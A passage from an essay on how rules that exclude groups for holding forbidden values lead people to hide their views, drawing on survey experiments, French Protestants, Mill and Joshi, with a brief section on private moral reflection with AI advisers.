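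Jiang and Yang (2013), in *Lying or Believing?*, compared how survey answers changed in Shanghai after the purge with how they changed elsewhere in China over the same weeks. Some questions had an obviously safe answer, such as whether "following the government can never be wrong", and on three of these Shanghai's answers became more supportive by 14% to 32% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. But on questions with no safe answer, reported happiness fell by 51% of a standard deviation and belief that the courts were independent fell by 42%. News of a corrupt leader also did little to convince people in Shanghai that officials had benefited most from the previous ten years.

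The survey from the previous year showed no similar fall in happiness at the end of September. Happiness is still an indirect measure of political opinion, because someone could be sad to lose a local hero while sincerely backing the government that removed him. After the purge, people in Shanghai also gave more supportive answers to older interviewers, who were easier to mistake for officials than student interviewers were. Jiang and Yang found no clear effect of the interviewer's age before the purge. These checks make fear a better explanation than a change of heart, though they don't show how many people lied.

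The gap between the two kinds of answer grew most among the richest fifth of residents, people with a college education, daily internet users and state employees. Employees of private firms also lost faith in the authorities, but they didn't profess more support. Jiang and Yang conclude that people falsify when they have both a reason to doubt the official account and a lot to lose by saying so. This is some of the best evidence that people hide more when they have more to lose, but it rests on small numbers. Only about 93 of the 400 people in the Shanghai sample had been to college.

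In later list experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party, the political scientist Wenfang Tang found no falsification, while other researchers found a substantial amount. Those who found it saw no sign that opposition was concentrated among wealthy, educated city-dwellers, so the Shanghai pattern may be specific to that purge.

### When classmates and neighbours are the audience

Most list experiments measure what people hide from an interviewer they will never meet again, while Kuran's theory is more about what they hide from people they know.

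In November 2019, Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, how far they agreed with 15 statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten concerned sensitive subjects such as Confederate statues and reparations for slavery. He promised half the students complete anonymity. He told the others that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and mentioned that the laboratory already had their names. (He never passed the names on.)

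This hint moved the average answer to the sensitive statements 0.24 standard deviations towards the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. Moderates and conservatives moved more than liberals did, so the public answers made the two groups seem much closer than they were. The difference between them was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

If every student added exactly two points to please the others, a visitor who knew about the pressure could correct for it, because a public 7 would always mean a private 5. But if some students add two points and others add none, a public 7 could mean a private 5 or a private 7. Braghieri calls this *scrambling*, and distinguishes it from *pooling*, in which people with different opinions all give the same popular answer. An exclusion rule could cause pooling at the boundary, as in the hundred-group example, and scrambling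 wherever some groups mind lying more than others.

Braghieri measured the loss by testing how well the answers predicted other facts about the students, such as how much of a possible $100 prize they would give anonymously to a women's organisation. Public answers carried 25% to 50% less information than private ones. The private answers therefore seem closer to what students would do when nobody was watching, which partly answers Sunstein's worry that a private view may be no truer than a public one. The published version added students from the University of California, San Diego, and its loss was 30% to 50%, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university.

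Other students guessed the average shift quite well, but most didn't realize that who shifted depended mainly on political leanings. They also treated a public statement as a much better clue to the speaker's politics than it was. A panel that judged groups by their opinions on harsh prisons could make the same mistake.

People may turn down money to avoid looking bad. Fiorin describes an experiment in which Americans could earn a bonus by letting researchers donate to an anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. Fewer accepted if they expected the surveyor to see their choice. This difference disappeared when participants thought that Donald Trump was popular, as the threshold model predicts.

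Men in Saudi Arabia underestimated each other's support for women working outside the home, even though they didn't lie to researchers about their own views. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh in sessions of 30, grouped by neighbourhood. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29 in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three quarters guessed too low.

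In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated how many others did. Half of the men answered through a list experiment instead, which put support at 80%, so the men apparently answered the anonymous survey truthfully. They misjudged each other mainly because they rarely discussed the subject, and those who discussed it frequently made only small errors. Silence was enough to produce pluralistic ignorance, even without false declarations. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely repeats the finding among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, although the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family.

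The mistake also affected what people did. Bursztyn and colleagues told half the men in their Riyadh experiment the true figure for their session, then let all the men choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. The study was too small to establish whether the information also led more wives to find work.

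These results make the small gaps in the review by Blair and colleagues less reassuring. People can be honest in an anonymous survey and still say nothing to their neighbours. A small difference between answers to a direct question and a list experiment mainly shows that the direct question was safe to answer honestly.

### When the wrong answer costs a legal right or a job

French marriage law after Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685 is a closer parallel to the form. Couples needed a Catholic wedding to be legally married, and the priest might first require them to attend Mass or renounce their faith. If they married before an outlawed pastor instead, the law treated their children as illegitimate, and relatives could contest an inheritance. Some couples went through the Catholic rites and then returned to secret worship, while others refused and took the risk. In 1787, Louis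 XVI let non-Catholics register their marriages without a Catholic ceremony, and couples registered marriages that were decades old.

Members of France's organised Protestant community hid their beliefs so that they could marry legally, though some were more willing to do so than others. But France also sent Protestants to prison and to the galleys for attending secret services, so nobody can tell how much of the hiding was for legal marriage. There is also no reliable count of the couples who pretended.

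English law set a narrower test for Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Acts of 1661 and 1673 reserved many public offices for people who took Anglican communion. Some Dissenters took it once, qualified, and went back to their own chapels. In 1697, London's Lord Mayor, Sir Humphrey Edwin, attended a Dissenting service in his official robes. Parliament banned the practice in 1711 but lifted the ban in 1719. These men performed the required act without hiding their beliefs. They could do this only because the law tested what they did in church. A Lord Mayor who had to swear that he preferred Anglican doctrine would have been in the same position as the religious community that believes in retribution.

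The nearest modern equivalent may be the diversity statement, in which applicants for university jobs explain their commitment to diversity and inclusion. In 2018–19, a hiring programme in the life sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, eliminated about three quarters of its eligible applicants on their diversity statements alone. Such screening gives applicants an obvious reason to write what the committee wants to read, but there is little research on whether they do. There seems to be no good estimate of how many misstate their values, or of how many people with acceptable values put off applying.

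Job applicants tend to describe themselves as more conscientious and emotionally stable on personality tests than people who take the same tests with nothing at stake. This suggests that people exaggerate these traits to get a job. But most people would like to be conscientious, so exaggerating that trait is probably easier than denying a moral conviction.

### How closely the evidence fits an exclusion rule

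| Evidence | Main pressure | Benefit depended on passing a test? | Organised groups? | Size of hiding measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for Putin | Fear of punishment | No | No | Yes, but disputed |
| Shanghai purge | Fear of punishment | No | No | Indirectly |
| California students | Social disapproval | No | No | Yes |
| Saudi husbands | Social disapproval | No | No | Yes, and little found |
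| French Protestants | Eligibility and punishment | Yes | Yes | No |
| English Dissenters | Eligibility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diversity statements | Eligibility | Yes | No | No |

None of the studies with good measurements involves an eligibility rule. The evidence solidly supports the modest claim that some people hide their views when an audience can punish them for honesty. It gives much weaker support to any particular number, such as the 20 groups in the first example.

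None of these studies varies the size of a prize while keeping everything else the same. The Shanghai results suggest that people with more to lose hide more, but the difference in stakes between a state employee and a shopkeeper is tiny compared with the difference between a salary and a thousand galaxies, so extrapolating that far would be reckless. The students in California shifted their answers with only their classmates' opinion at stake, so people may hide some of their views even without a large prize, but this doesn't show that hiding keeps increasing with the size of the prize.

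A student answering a survey has a few seconds to decide what to say, while a community could spend years preparing its declaration and training its representatives. That should make the community's lies more convincing, but far more people have to keep the secret. The French case suggests that large communities can do this for generations, though not uniformly.

Researchers could get somewhat closer by inviting real clubs or congregations to apply for grants of different sizes, randomly requiring some of them to declare certain values, and comparing the declarations with secret ballots of the members. If hiding rose steadily with the size of the grant, the argument about exclusion rules would be stronger. If it levelled off at small sums because the remaining groups refused to lie, many dissenters might stay open about their views even when the prize was very large.

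## What moral deliberation loses when dissent is hidden

The religious community's false "no" on the form is more convincing if the community also falsifies its knowledge. It has to hide both its belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and the centuries of sermons and legal commentaries in its libraries that explain why.

### Hiding the reasons

Some of what the community hides would be useful to groups that reject retribution. Suppose it ran courts for three hundred years before the agreement and noticed that the families of murder victims took revenge less often when they had seen the murderer suffer. A group that hates all suffering might want to know this, because a long feud can cause more suffering than a punishment. But the community can't explain how it knows without drawing attention to its courts, so it says nothing.

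If a group hides its belief in retribution and others ask why it changed its mind, it might publish a pamphlet arguing that nobody deserves anything, because every action has causes outside the person's control. The community's scholars think this argument is weak. Readers who don't know that will take the pamphlet as a former opponent's testimony, which is usually more persuasive than another essay from the winning side. The public record then contains too few arguments for retribution and too many against it.

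The damage depends on how other people form their beliefs. Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, distinguishes hard beliefs, which rest on a person's own observation, inference and analysis, from soft beliefs, which rest only on other people seeming to hold them. Someone who rejects retribution after studying the arguments has a hard belief, while someone who rejects it because all decent people do has a soft one. Most people's beliefs on most moral questions are presumably soft, since nobody has time to work through them all. A false pamphlet may not fool someone with a hard belief, but a few dozen could be the only reason someone with a soft belief thinks the matter is settled.

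### Three engineers and a jar of marbles

People who know that others are under pressure to keep quiet should be less confident in the accepted view, even if they can't find a flaw in the arguments they have heard. The philosopher Joshi defends this claim with two examples in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*.

In the first, three engineers look after a dam. It supplies power and irrigation, and local politicians are proud of it, so nobody welcomes doubts about its safety. Five facts of equal weight bear on whether it will hold. The two reassuring ones are that the builders used proper materials and that the structural engineering is good. The three worrying ones are that rainfall has been unusually high, the spillway has defects, and the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. All three engineers know both reassuring facts, but each knows only one of the worrying facts and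 keeps it to himself.

Each engineer knows two facts that suggest the dam will hold and one that suggests it will break, and reasons correctly from them that it will hold. If the engineers pooled what they knew, they would have three facts suggesting that it will break and only two suggesting that it will hold, and they would conclude that it will break.

An engineer who remembers that his colleagues are under the same pressure should wonder what they aren't telling him. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that each of them is hiding a separate worry. There is then a 25% chance that neither is, in which case the evidence suggests the dam will hold. There is a 50% chance that exactly one is, which leaves the evidence evenly balanced, and a 25% chance that both are, in which case the dam will probably break. (These percentages are not Joshi's.) Joshi concludes that the engineer should lower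 his confidence and perhaps suspend judgment, though he needn't go as far as he would if he heard about the spillway and the pipe.

Groups handle scattered information badly even when nobody is afraid to speak. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups of students to choose between three candidates for student president. More than 80% of the groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the facts, but fewer than a quarter did when the facts in his favour were scattered among the members, an arrangement psychologists call a *hidden profile*. People tend to discuss what everybody already knows, and Joshi points out that pressure to agree with the dominant opinion can only make this worse.

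His second example is an opaque jar of 100 marbles, some red and some blue. Someone shakes it, takes ten from the top, and gets eight blue and two red. She hasn't seen the other 90, but the ten are a fair sample, so she can be fairly confident that most of the marbles are blue.

Then she learns that the red marbles are heavier, and heavy marbles sink when the jar is shaken. She can now infer much less from her ten marbles. If a red marble is only a quarter as likely as a blue one to end up near the top, she should expect to draw eight blue and two red from a jar with equal numbers of each. Arguments against the accepted view are like the red marbles, because the stronger the pressure against them, the less likely they are to be voiced.

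In Joshi's terms, the pressure is a partial, prima facie *defeater*, meaning a reason to give up a belief or hold it less firmly. It is partial because it may only lower confidence, and prima facie because a further fact could cancel it. Suppose the red marbles are heavy because they contain iron, and a magnet above the jar pulls them back up. She could trust her sample again if she knew that the magnet exactly offset the extra weight, but she would have to know how strong the magnet was. Contrarians who enjoy defending forbidden views might similarly offset the pressure behind an agreement, but it would be hard to show that they made up for everyone who stayed silent.

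The argument applies only when people are punished for reaching a disapproved conclusion, however careful they were. A journal that rejects studies with sloppy statistics, by contrast, discourages bad evidence whatever conclusion it supports. Joshi imagines a dictatorship called Utopia, where economists who reported bad news were never heard from again. The remaining economists present graphs in which nobody can find an error, and all the graphs show a booming economy. The graphs deserve little trust, but Utopia's weather forecasts are probably reliable, since forecasters aren't under the same pressure.

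An exclusion rule applies the bad kind of pressure by design, because the religious community loses its share for writing "yes" however good its reasons are. As in Utopia, the rule would damage some debates more than others, and those about subjects far from the forbidden list could stay as reliable as before.

### Mill on the right to contradict

Joshi offers his argument as a way to make sense of a claim the philosopher John Stuart Mill made in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that people are justified in acting on an opinion only if everyone has complete liberty to contradict it. He applied this even to Newton's physics, which he thought people could not trust as fully as they do if nobody were allowed to question it.

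This looks too strong. Physicists in 1859, when *On Liberty* appeared, had excellent evidence for Newton's theory, and it is not obvious why pressure from their colleagues should affect how good that evidence was. Joshi replies that strong pressure would have kept contrary evidence from turning up. Someone who noticed a small anomaly would have had little reason to risk his career by reporting it, since one anomaly would not have overturned the theory. Others would not have looked for anomalies. In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the difference in 1915.

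Mill worried less about the law than about stigma, especially when it threatened people's livelihoods. He thought legal penalties in England did most of their harm by strengthening that stigma. If he was right, a list of forbidden values could silence people the rule doesn't cover. For example, a philosopher with no claim to any galaxy might avoid defending retribution simply because a hundred groups had officially declared it unacceptable.

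Mill gives a similar example. English courts in his time could refuse to hear a witness who did not profess belief in God and an afterlife, on the theory that such a person had no reason to tell the truth. Mill remarked that the rule let atheists testify if they were willing to lie about their beliefs, and punished only those who had shown their honesty by admitting them. The courts also lost the testimony of the people they excluded.

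Mill had a separate argument for cases in which the accepted opinion is true. People who never hear anyone defend retribution may be right to reject it, but they will not know why it is wrong. In geometry this hardly matters, since all the arguments are on one side. In morals and politics, he thought, three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answers to the arguments for rival opinions. He also thought that people who hold a belief without knowing its grounds tend to abandon it at the first plausible objection. If an exclusion rule meant that nobody had to argue against retribution for 300 years, one good speech in its favour might persuade far more people than it would today.

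### A long reflection with some answers ruled out

Some political theorists want to improve public debate without controlling its outcome. In a deliberative opinion poll, for example, organisers bring together a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss it, and ask what they think. Other theorists also want better dialogue but would rule out some outcomes in advance. In *Insincere deliberation and democratic failure* (1998), Kuran argues that both kinds of reform overlook the social pressures that discourage honest speech. He expects people to keep hiding their views in new forums unless political institutions protect dissenters and the public comes to admire candour.

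A long reflection with an exclusion rule would belong to the second kind. Its advocates hope that more time and better conditions will reveal moral mistakes, but more time doesn't help people who have the same reason to keep quiet throughout.

The forbidden view would also lose its best advocates. In the 1980s, American students demanded that their universities sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Someone could oppose apartheid and still think that sanctions would hurt black South Africans more than they helped. But as Loury recalls, the most visible proponent of that argument was the South African government, so anyone else who made it seemed to be on the wrong side. American activists did not take it seriously even from people who had fought apartheid all their lives, such as the politician Helen Suzman. Few university administrators openly argued for keeping the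 shares. The activists may have been right about sanctions, but many universities decided without properly debating what sanctions would do.

Under an exclusion rule, the religious community is in Suzman's position. It obeys the ban on retributive punishment and has thought about retribution for centuries, so it could make the case for reconsidering the ban better than anyone. If it stays quiet, the others will hear that case mainly from groups they have good reason to fear.

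The rule-makers therefore have less reason to be confident in their list. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that a good argument for retribution exists which they haven't heard. If it existed, someone would voice it 90% of the time in an open debate. If they hold that debate and nobody offers one, the chance that they are missing something falls to about 9%. But if the rule makes people so cautious that they would voice the argument only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 44%.

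These invented figures probably overstate the loss for retribution, which philosophers debated openly for centuries before any rule existed. The rule-makers can still read Kant's arguments and the replies to them, so they would miss only what people might have added after the rule took effect. The loss would be much larger for a moral question that first came up after that, because there would be no earlier open debate to consult.

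The list may still be right. The rule-makers could be confident that groups who torture for pleasure should get no galaxies, since an honest debate would be very unlikely to change that conclusion. They should be less sure of the entries that reasonable people would dispute if they could speak freely.

### Where experts know better

Pressure to keep quiet may sometimes help people find the truth. The philosopher Endre Begby describes what he calls *evidential preemption*, in which a speaker warns listeners about contrary evidence before they come across it. A doctor might tell her patients that a forthcoming study links a vaccine to autism, but that its sample was small and better studies have found no link. The patients could not have judged the study themselves, but they now know she has already taken it into account.

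Joshi accepts that in cases like this it can be good to discourage people from spreading the misleading study, since the doctor's warning will not reach everybody. But the case for trusting the doctor depends on her having seen a fair sample of the evidence. If doctors also suffered for reporting problems with vaccines, her warning would deserve much less trust. The three engineers were also experts, and trusting them would not have made anyone safer.

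Preemption can also help people who don't deserve trust. *Evidential Preemption* (2021), Simon Fraser University's notice about Begby's work, mentions grooming an audience for misinformation in its subtitle. Begby thinks listeners who accept a preemptive warning may be perfectly rational, even in a cult.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, thinks this overstates what the warning can do. If a stranger says that it is two o'clock but that other people may say four, one should trust her less than if she had just said two, because her warning is evidence that others disagree. Such a warning seems to work when a law professor comments on a Supreme Court decision because listeners already know that she understands the law better than most people they will meet. If an equally eminent professor takes the other side, her warning gives them no reason to ignore him. Begby replied to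 similar criticism from the philosopher Thomas Kelly that the warning makes some difference when listeners trust the first expert and know nothing about the second. Butzer thinks they should still take the disagreement into account, but earlier, when they hear the warning.

Butzer seems to be right about this, which makes the expert defence hard to apply to an exclusion rule. We would have to know that the rule-makers judge retribution better than the people who believe in it. Moral philosophers know the arguments better than most people, but they disagree about retribution, as the two professors do. Experts can settle some related factual questions, such as whether harsh sentences deter murder, and a criminologist could reasonably warn people about a bad study of deterrence. But no record of past successes shows whose judgment to trust on whether anyone deserves to suffer.

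As a rough test for where harmful pressure is likely, Joshi suggests asking whether people in a field are emotionally invested in the answer. Hardly anyone cares which of two materials conducts electricity better, but people's answers to moral, political and religious questions are often part of their identities. His test implies that people should be least confident about many of the questions they care about most.

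Joshi argues that defenders of exclusion cannot drop their claim to expertise and rely only on the claim that people are easily misled. In Joshi's example, Benazir has evidence for some claim, Carol is sure the claim is false, and Arturo has no opinion. Carol can punish Benazir for sharing her evidence with Arturo. Since people examine arguments less carefully when they like the conclusion, Carol is probably a worse judge of the evidence than Arturo is. Even if Carol is perfectly rational, she doesn't know everything Arturo knows, and Benazir's evidence might justify the claim when combined with what he knows. Carol would be entitled to intervene only if she were a genuine expert and Arturo were not.

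Mill also argues from history that people make their worst mistakes when they suppress an opinion as immoral or impious. His main examples are the executions of Socrates and Jesus. These examples are a lopsided sample, because people remember the suppressed doctrines that later won and forget the vicious or silly ones that stigma may have stopped early. They still show that sincere and respectable people can be disastrously wrong about which values are intolerable.

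### Arguing for a view one does not hold

Someone could defend a forbidden value without believing in it. Lawyers argue for clients they think are guilty, and philosophy teachers defend theories they reject. Mill noted that the Catholic Church heard a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint, and he thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people would have to invent some. An agreement could provide for a devil's advocate for every value it forbids, so that no group would have to admit to holding one.

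Mill thought a devil's advocate was an inferior substitute for a real opponent. He thought people should hear arguments from those who "actually believe them" and defend them as well as they can, because students don't feel the full force of the other side when teachers present it along with their own refutations. He is supported by experiments in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated a group's thinking more than someone assigned to dissent.

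A devil's advocate also knows only what is already public. If the owners of the dam had hired someone to argue that it would break, he could have said that spillways sometimes have defects, but not that this one did, because the engineer who knew wasn't talking. Similarly, an advocate for retribution could present Kant's arguments well without mentioning what the community learned from three hundred years of running courts.

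Voicing a view one doesn't hold can also be dangerous, if listeners take it for the speaker's own. In November 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, gave a speech for the fiftieth anniversary of the Nazi pogrom known as Kristallnacht. He condemned the violence, but also described matter-of-factly how Hitler's successes and the contempt for Jews had seemed to ordinary Germans at the time. Some members of the audience walked out, and he had to resign. Loury stresses that nobody accused Jenninger of antisemitism, and that he was well known as an opponent of Nazism and a friend of Israel. One analyst thought this reputation had made him careless about marking which thoughts were not his own.

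Jenninger was not even defending the view he described. A group that volunteered to argue for retribution would take a bigger risk, because the other groups would wonder why it had volunteered and why it argued so well. The religious community would make an excellent devil's advocate, and would probably refuse for that reason. Formally appointing someone, perhaps by lot, would remove some of this suspicion, but the person chosen might argue the case badly.

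The objection therefore holds for arguments that are already well known. It is much weaker for arguments that people would discover only if they cared about the conclusion, and it has almost no force for facts that only believers know. A devil's advocate also can't easily tell whether the other side has answered him. Mill asks how anyone can know that a reply is satisfactory if dissenters have no chance to show that it isn't.

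### Private reflection with AI advisers

Public debate would matter less if people could think just as well in private. Forethought expects that very capable AI will let each person run billions of personal reflection processes, which simulate what that person would conclude after millions of years of thought from different starting points. It also expects AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human and to produce arguments that people might never have thought of. The essay raises this to ask whether people would come to agree, not to propose a replacement for public debate. But if everyone could hear the best case for retribution from an AI adviser in private, it might not matter that nobody made it in public.

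This is a better answer than the devil's advocate. No group would have to volunteer, and an adviser could probably put the case as forcefully as any believer. It would help most where people disagree because of a factual or logical mistake, since they could correct it without telling anyone.

People would have to trust that their conversations with the advisers were private before asking about forbidden values. A group that expects inspectors to read its questions won't ask whether suffering can be good in itself. The builders might also stop the advisers from defending forbidden values, for the same reasons the rule-makers forbade those values.

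People may also not want to hear the case for a view they reject. Forethought compares AI advisers to the advisers whom politicians choose today. Politicians pick people who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is fundamentally wrong. Likewise, some people might accept only reflection that could never overturn their religion or environmentalism. A group that finds retribution disgusting has no particular reason to ask for the best argument for it. In a public debate, the group might hear that argument anyway while waiting for the next item on the agenda.

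Even a willing listener might not follow the argument. An adviser might find a consideration that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection, but that person may have only an afternoon to consider it. Forethought compares the problem to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

Advisers would not solve the engineers' problem either, unless they could share what they learned. Even a very capable adviser to the religious community could not tell other groups about the old courts without exposing the community. The other groups' advisers might guess that such evidence existed, as Joshi recommends, but they would not have the evidence itself.

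The biggest difficulty is that the groups decide jointly what belongs on the forbidden list. Suppose sixty of the hundred groups privately conclude, with excellent advice, that belief in retribution should come off the list. Each still loses its share if it seems to hold the belief, and each may think it is the only group to have changed its mind. The rule would then stay the same even though their private values had improved.

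Forethought warns that private reflection could also push the groups' moral views further apart. The groups would still have to decide together what to tolerate, and to do that, they need to know what the others think.

### A group's own thinking

The harm described so far falls on everyone else. It is harder to say whether hiding a value also makes a group reason less well about it.

Mill thought that the ban on heresy did the most harm to people who were not heretics. He had in mind clever but timid people who drop a line of thought because it might lead to an irreligious or immoral conclusion. A secular group with acceptable values might likewise start to wonder whether some wrongdoers deserve worse than they get, but stop when it saw what it might conclude, and so never form a view that it would need to hide.

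An exclusion rule may also preserve some of the values it was meant to discourage. Mill pointed out that when heretics keep quiet, nobody discusses their opinions thoroughly, so the ones that could not survive discussion do not disappear. If the religious community has a bad argument for retribution but keeps it private, no outsider will ever show what is wrong with it.

Joshi argues in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* that people cannot reason well in isolation, partly because they do not notice what they fail to understand. He cites a study in which people rated how well they understood everyday objects such as zippers and flush toilets. When asked to explain in detail how the objects worked, many couldn't, and they lowered their ratings sharply. Members of the religious community might feel just as sure that they understand why wrongdoers deserve to suffer, until someone asks how much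 suffering a particular theft deserves and why it is not half as much, which fellow believers may never do.

A community is less isolated than a single person, though. Religious scholars often argue fiercely with one another, and this community has its own schools where they can do so. It can also read everything that outsiders publish against retribution, since the rule forbids none of that. By Mill's standard of knowing the other side's case as well as one's own, the community could end up understanding the question better than the groups that would have excluded it. But outsiders cannot read its replies, so the community couldn't find out whether its replies would hold up against their objections. Scattered believers with no schools of their own would lack even these internal arguments.

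## Exclusion rules that would cause less hiding, and their costs

The rule-makers could stop asking groups what they believe. If the agreement banned only the practice of retributive punishment, the religious community could explain its theology openly and still keep its share. It would have nothing to hide, so its silence could not lead others to stay silent, mislead trading partners or deprive others of its arguments. Other changes would weaken the motive to hide or repair some of the damage afterwards, but all of them have costs.

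### Judging conduct instead of belief

A rule about conduct needs some other way to deal with planned defectors, such as a deposit. Suppose each group deposits resources worth 0.5, half the value of inclusion in the first version of the hundred-group example, and forfeits them if inspectors catch it breaking the terms. If inspectors catch 80% of breaches, a group that would gain 0.3 by cheating expects to lose 0.4, so it has no reason to cheat. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The religious community expects to lose nothing because it will keep its promises.

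A rule that restricts conduct rather than beliefs works only if inspectors can detect most breaches. If they can't, the rule-makers have reason to care about beliefs, since a group that longs to punish wrongdoers is more likely to try it in secret than one that finds the idea disgusting.

A deposit also wouldn't stop the community from lawfully voting to loosen the ban. Constitutions address this problem by putting some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking. Goldstein and Salib suggest doing so to stop easily copied AI voters from outvoting humans, and give the US Bill of Rights as an example. If repeal took ninety of the hundred votes, the ban would survive even if thirty believing groups persuaded fifty others. But if the ban turned out to be a moral mistake, the eighty groups that had noticed would be unable to repeal it.

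Conduct rules can also be oppressive. Forethought points out that a majority could ban activities that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. For example, a group that considers punishment its most sacred duty may not be satisfied with a rule that lets it talk about punishment but not carry it out.

Finally, a ban on conduct can turn into a ban on belief. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), the Supreme Court upheld a Mormon's conviction for bigamy on the principle that laws may govern what people do but not what they believe. In *Davis v. Beason* (1890), it upheld the Idaho oath that had kept Mormons from voting, reasoning that a state could also punish people for encouraging a crime. Samuel Davis, who brought the case, was a church member who had sworn the oath in order to vote.

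### Narrower and clearer boundaries

If the rule-makers insist on judging values, they could forbid fewer of them. Suppose they decide that only the ten most extreme groups are intolerable, and move the limit from 0.7 to 0.9. The prize is 1, each unit of insincerity subtracts 5, and there are no inspectors. The 20 groups that used to hide can now declare their values honestly. But the ten groups beyond 0.9, which used to stay openly outside because the lie was too big, now need a lie of at most 0.1. That subtracts at most 0.5, which is less than the prize, so all ten hide. The number of groups hiding falls from 20 to ten, but the rule no longer keeps anybody out.

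This result depends on treating values as points on a line, where a group can always tell a slightly smaller lie. If no small lie could make a love of cruelty look acceptable, the worst groups might still stay outside. Even so, narrowing a rule mainly helps the groups it newly admits.

Clearer wording would help groups that were never meant to be excluded. The rule-makers could publish a list of opinions that never count as evidence of forbidden values, such as support for harsh prisons. A secular group that thinks harsh prisons prevent murders could then say so safely. This would reduce hiding among acceptable groups and bring back some of the arguments they had withheld, but real believers in retribution could use the same list to hide their values. Other groups could also still treat the listed opinions as signs of forbidden values.

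A narrow rule may widen over time. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, simulate an authority that dislikes both dissent and the expense of punishing it. In each round, the authority makes a small random change to its tolerance, surveillance or penalties, and keeps the change if its total costs fall. In one run with 100,000 people, it starts out intolerant but too weak to enforce its wishes. Punishing nearly everyone would be expensive, so it becomes more tolerant for about 250 rounds, until it allows everything. Over the next 500 rounds, it gradually lowers its tolerance again while increasing its surveillance and penalties. The most outspoken people at first hold back only a little to stay within the limit, but the limit keeps falling.

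In these simulations, the chance that a moderate authority ends up suppressing dissent depends heavily on whether people are willing to accept punishment early on. If groups under an exclusion rule behaved similarly, each small, sensible lie would make the next restriction easier to impose. The founders could guard against this by requiring far more votes to add a value to the forbidden list than to remove one, but they would then find it hard to respond to a terrible value that nobody had thought of.

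### Smaller penalties

An all-or-nothing penalty gives a group just outside the limit a large reward for a tiny lie. Suppose a group's share shrinks gradually, from a full share at 0.7 to nothing at 1. With a prize of 1, a group that lowers its declaration by 0.03 regains a tenth of a share, worth 0.1, but loses 0.15 by being insincere. No group gains by lying, so all thirty declare their values openly and keep 15 shares between them. Under the all-or-nothing rule, 20 groups hid and kept 20 shares. The gradual rule therefore gives less to groups with forbidden values and reveals who they are.

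With a prize of 2, a group regains 0.2 by telling the same small lie, and all thirty groups hide as before. Keeping them honest would require shares to start shrinking below 0.6, which would penalise at least ten groups that nobody wanted to exclude.

Daymude and colleagues find that gradual penalties also change who speaks. In their model, each person wants to dissent by some amount between 0 and 1 and chooses how much to express. Let τ be the amount the authority tolerates, β the person's boldness, ψ the size of the penalty, and ν the chance that the authority notices even the mildest dissent. (More blatant dissent is easier to notice.) Under a flat penalty, people who want to go beyond τ retreat to it unless they want to dissent by more than

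(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ),

in which case they say everything they want to. If the penalty grows in proportion to the offence, people speak freely up to

½ [τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)]

and those who want to say more stop there. Suppose τ is 0.2, β is 2 and ν is 0.5. With a flat penalty of 1, or a proportional one of 2 per unit, the cutoff is 0.6 in both cases. But the flat penalty silences people who want to dissent by between 0.2 and 0.6 and leaves the extremists talking. The proportional one leaves the moderates free to speak and makes the extremists tone it down. A debate about a forbidden value would probably be much better with the moderates in it.

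The rule-makers could also guarantee every group a small share of resources, whatever it believes. Forethought notes that some moral views are easily satisfied, so a small fraction of all resources could give their holders something close to the best future they can imagine. A community that wants one quiet planet would have little reason to lie if it were sure of getting it. But a community that wants to save as many souls as possible would still have a reason to lie, because it would want far more than a small share. A cruel group could also use even a small share to make threats.

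Exclusion could also be temporary. If an excluded group missed only a tenth of the value of inclusion, its loss would be 0.1 and only about two groups would hide. But the group's return must not depend on renouncing its belief, or it would have the same reason to lie, only later.

### A forum whose statements do not count

Even under a strict rule, groups could agree on a place where nothing anyone says affects eligibility. People would still have a motive to lie on the form, but this might recover some of the lost arguments. Legislatures have a similar protection. Under the English Bill of Rights of 1689, courts cannot hold members of Parliament accountable for what they say in its debates.

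Listeners will remember what they hear, so if the religious community describes what it learned from three hundred years of running courts, inspectors will know where to look for old sermons. The agreement could require inspectors to prove that they would have found the sermons anyway, which would be hard to do honestly. The community could submit its evidence anonymously, but few other groups have run such courts, so everyone might guess who wrote it.

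Groups would also have to trust the promise of immunity, and people who remember critics being punished after an invitation to speak will be slow to believe it. In 1956 and 1957, Mao's government invited Chinese intellectuals to criticise the Communist Party. Many did, and the party then labelled more than half a million people "rightists". Some lost their jobs and others went to labour camps.

In *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, Ferejohn reports the political theorist Stephen Holmes's argument that rulers find it hard to get people to bring them bad news, even when they need it to make useful laws, and that irrevocably giving up some of their powers can help. A forum should therefore be safer if the panel that judges eligibility has no power to close it or reopen its records. But the panel could not then act on anything it heard there, even a group's open admission that it planned to build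 torture chambers. Most people would want an exception for that, and each exception makes the panel's promise not to act harder to trust.

### Secret ballots and sealed votes
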